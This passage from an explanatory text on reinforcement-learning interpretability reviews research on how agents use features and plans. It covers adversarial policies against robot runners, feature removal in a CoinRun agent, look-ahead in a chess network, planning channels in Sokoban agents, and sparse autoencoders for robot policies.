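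Scores may also be on different scales. In Asterix, replacing the main character with Obelix raised the score for random play from 219 to 2,063, apparently because the objects in that version are worth more points. DQN's score still fell from 10,212 to 3,812. Subtracting the random score does not fully correct for the difference in scale, because each success still adds more points than before. A count of collected objects would be easier to compare.

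For Pong, the most useful measures are the share of incoming balls that the agent returns and how far its paddle is from the ball when it misses. They help distinguish between failures that may both lead to a poor score. An agent that returns every ball but cannot score has lost its ability to attack, while one that misses by a consistent distance in the direction of the opponent's paddle has probably been following that paddle.

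| Possible cause of a fall | Control | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is unfamiliar | Alter an equally large area that should not matter | The score falls just as much |
| The game is harder | Train a new agent on the altered game | The new agent also plays badly |
| The source of points is gone | Record which events earned points before the change | Most of them can no longer happen |
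| The agent has lost a cue | Shift the cue by a known distance | The agent's errors follow the shift |

Hiding an opponent can even improve an agent's play. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used games between two simulated humanoid robots and trained an attacker to beat an agent whose weights stayed fixed. In one game, the attacker had to stop a runner from reaching a line. It learned to win without standing up, by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner stumble.

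The researchers then blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal opponent but much better against the attacker, because the attacker's strange movements could no longer affect its choices. A test with a single opponent therefore cannot show whether seeing the opponent helps an agent in general.

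## Looking inside the network for features and plans

Hiding or freezing an opponent shows whether an agent depends on it now, but a plan concerns moves that the agent has not made yet. Suppose White can win a chess game by playing a knight to g6, which Black must capture with a pawn, and then moving a rook to h4 for checkmate. A saliency map of this position might mark h4 because the network is responding to a current threat, because it has computed that the rook will land there, or because it has learned that h4 often matters in similar positions. The square would look equally bright in all three cases. The same problem affects SARFA's chess maps and the Atari maps from which Greydanus and colleagues inferred aiming and tunnelling.

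To show that an agent has a plan, researchers need to find something inside the network that represents a future action or situation, and show that changing this representation changes the agent's behaviour to match. Finding the representation isn't enough, because a network can contain information that it never uses. A change in behaviour isn't enough either, because almost any damage to a network changes what it does.

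### Shrinking the agent's memory

If an agent has a plan that lasts for many frames, its memory is an obvious place to look for it. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory by 1 per cent, the policy in Pong and Breakout changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The results for Space Invaders were less clear.

The researchers suspected that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment. They could have tested this by also shrinking the network's encoding of the current frame by 1 per cent and comparing the two curves. But even if only the memory curve peaked then, that would not show that the agent had a plan, since it may just need to remember which way the ball was moving.

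### Removing a feature from a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked for features in the middle of a network. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent had no memory and received one 64 × 64 frame at a time, with the player's speed drawn in one corner.

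The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers instead of the pixels. This divided the value estimate among the layer's 32 filters at each location. They used a statistical method to combine the filters into a few features, and named each feature after the objects that activated it most. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left.

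These features can show what the network mistakes an object for, which a heat map of pixels cannot. In one frame, the value estimate dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step because the buzzsaw feature responded to the player's crouching figure. In another, it rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the coin feature responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background.

To test the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activations, and the edit removes that direction from every activation a before it reaches the next layer:

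a′ = a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] × v

If v involved only the fifth filter, for example, the edit would set that filter's output to zero. The real features were close to this case. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
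| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent ran into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures hardly changed. General damage to the network would have made every kind of failure more common. The second edit was less specific, as it also increased collisions with right-moving enemies eightfold, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

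As the last row shows, removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points, while making the buzzsaws invisible raised it by almost 32. Repeated editing achieved no more than about half the full effect without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The experiment goes beyond an input map because it identifies a part of the network that the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws. It isn't evidence of a plan, because the buzzsaw is already on the screen. A feature that raises the value estimate doesn't reveal the agent's goal either. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level, so the network can use either as a sign that success is near.

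This approach may also work less well on Atari agents. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they found that 20 per cent of the features made sense after training on 100 levels and 84 per cent after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces features people can understand, but consider this highly unproven, partly because the ratings were subjective.

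### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The puzzle with the rook on h4 is one of their examples. The full program searches through future moves, but the researchers used only its policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of the program.

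The network is a transformer, a type built mainly from attention layers, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. A researcher can therefore change what it stores about h4 without touching the rest of the board. Jenner and colleagues did this with activation patching:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, where a different move is best.
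3. Run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker network, to avoid measuring simple rules of thumb that both networks had learned. They also used only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, which left 22,500 out of 900,000. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which the third move, counting both sides, is the player's second.

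In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

They also found an attention unit that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Setting the unit's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

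Finally, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity. Given the square of the first move, the probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe trained the same way on a network with random weights reached only 15 per cent, so the probe could not have worked out the answer by itself. Probing shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that the network uses what it stores at that square comes from patching.

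Another experiment suggests that the network calculates some consequences of a move before making it. The results make it less likely that the network just recognises a mating pattern and stores part of it at h4, without working through the moves in order. Some attention units follow the moves of one type of piece, so they could help work out what a rook would do from its future square. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped these units from carrying information out of the third move's square, except back to the square the piece would come from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles, while blocking the units for other types of piece had little effect.

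The selection of puzzles limits the finding. The opponent replies on the square where the first move landed in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection. The effects were weaker when the reply was on a different square. Patching the square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, although ordinary look-ahead would have to account for the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be too obvious to matter.

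Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe still found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles that had two good first moves, which the network rated about equally probable. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is closer to comparing two plans than anything in the earlier study. But the mechanisms varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

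### A solution that the network does not play

A network may work out the right moves but play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activity of each layer of the same chess network into its output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, where a probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

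The correct line in most of these puzzles involves a sacrifice, but the network usually ranked a quiet move higher. The researchers suspected that its last layers biased it towards safer moves. When they shifted a late layer's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues take this as causal evidence that a preference for safety had overridden the solution. But puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them even without a hidden solution. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change recovered 62.4 per cent of the solutions that had appeared in an earlier layer and then disappeared, and solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The higher rate for hidden solutions suggests that they helped, but they do not account for the whole improvement.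 Whatever the cause, predicting the network's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer in thousands of positions.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The agent has no separate model for simulating moves, but its network updates its memory three times before each action. They avoided saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective, an objection they took from Atrey and colleagues.

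They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never.

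The agent's memory has three layers, each a grid with the same layout as the board and 32 numbers for each square. A probe takes the 32 numbers g for one square in one layer and computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k. With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, too few to work out a route through the maze. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw contents of the same square.

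The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the route first ran through a corridor that would not work and then changed. These hand-picked examples are weak evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are supported by a larger test in which the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra memory updates. The predictions became more accurate with more updates, although nothing on the board had moved.

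They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route, using rotations and reflections of 25 designs for each of two tests. In one test the agent had to walk the long route, and in the other it had to push a box along it. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's own weights to the memory at selected squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

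| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors also worked surprisingly often, though their success varied from one set to another, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Disrupting the short route is evidently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. But the probe weights worked much more reliably, and the agent then completed a long sequence of moves that it would not normally have made, which is evidence an input map could not have provided.

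The weights for "never" might have made a square look blocked, as if by a wall, without directly changing the agent's intentions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps with this question because it traced how a similar agent builds its routes. It found that 59 of the 96 channels in that agent's memory store future movements. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right.

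The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative value in the same channels that represent the routes, and this value spreads back along the route and erases it. Marking a square as blocked is therefore closely related to removing it from the plan. When two directions are both active on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

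The researchers tested their labels by erasing what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four other trained networks.

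They also showed that probes can be misleading. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement forced the chosen action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on an earlier probe. The earlier probe had also given weight to channels that accompany the plan but don't control it. For box movements the difference was small, 86.3 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent.

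This is much stronger evidence of planning than the chess studies provide, because it shows how the weights construct and revise a route. The agent still evaluates routes crudely. It loses 0.1 points for every step, but the channels do not seem to record the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose a longer one. Sokoban is also unusually convenient for this research, because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. The Pong agent's memory has no such layout, so finding a plan there would be harder.

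### Features inside robot policies

Experiments like Kim and Park's, which remove camera images or instructions, show which inputs a robot policy needs, but not what it computes from them. The numbers inside the policy's network are also hard to interpret one at a time. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), each number mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as gripper movement, is spread over several numbers.

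A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these quantities. It converts a list of activations into a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that longer list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries at once, so each entry may come to represent one recognisable quantity.

A label for such an entry needs the same kind of test as the buzzsaw feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits the entries while the robot acts and checks how the edits change the robot's behaviour. The paper also warns that a robot can succeed at a task without an understanding that carries over to other situations, so its internal features may not match the concepts a person would use.

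Like the chess network, robot policies may contain information that does not control their actions. To study this, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) passes the activity of intermediate layers through the policy's own output stage and compares the resulting movements under different instructions from the same starting state. Reusing the output stage avoids one weakness of probes, which are newly trained classifiers that could pick up information the policy ignores.

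Another option is to build the plan into the policy. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy a separate component that represents a range of possible plans, such as which object to pick up or which route to take. Selecting a plan in this component raised the share of runs that followed the request from 48 to 94 per cent, while applying the same guidance directly to the policy's actions gave no reliable improvement. The plan component therefore influences what the robot does, but because the researchers built it in, the result does not show that ordinary robot policies form plans of their own.
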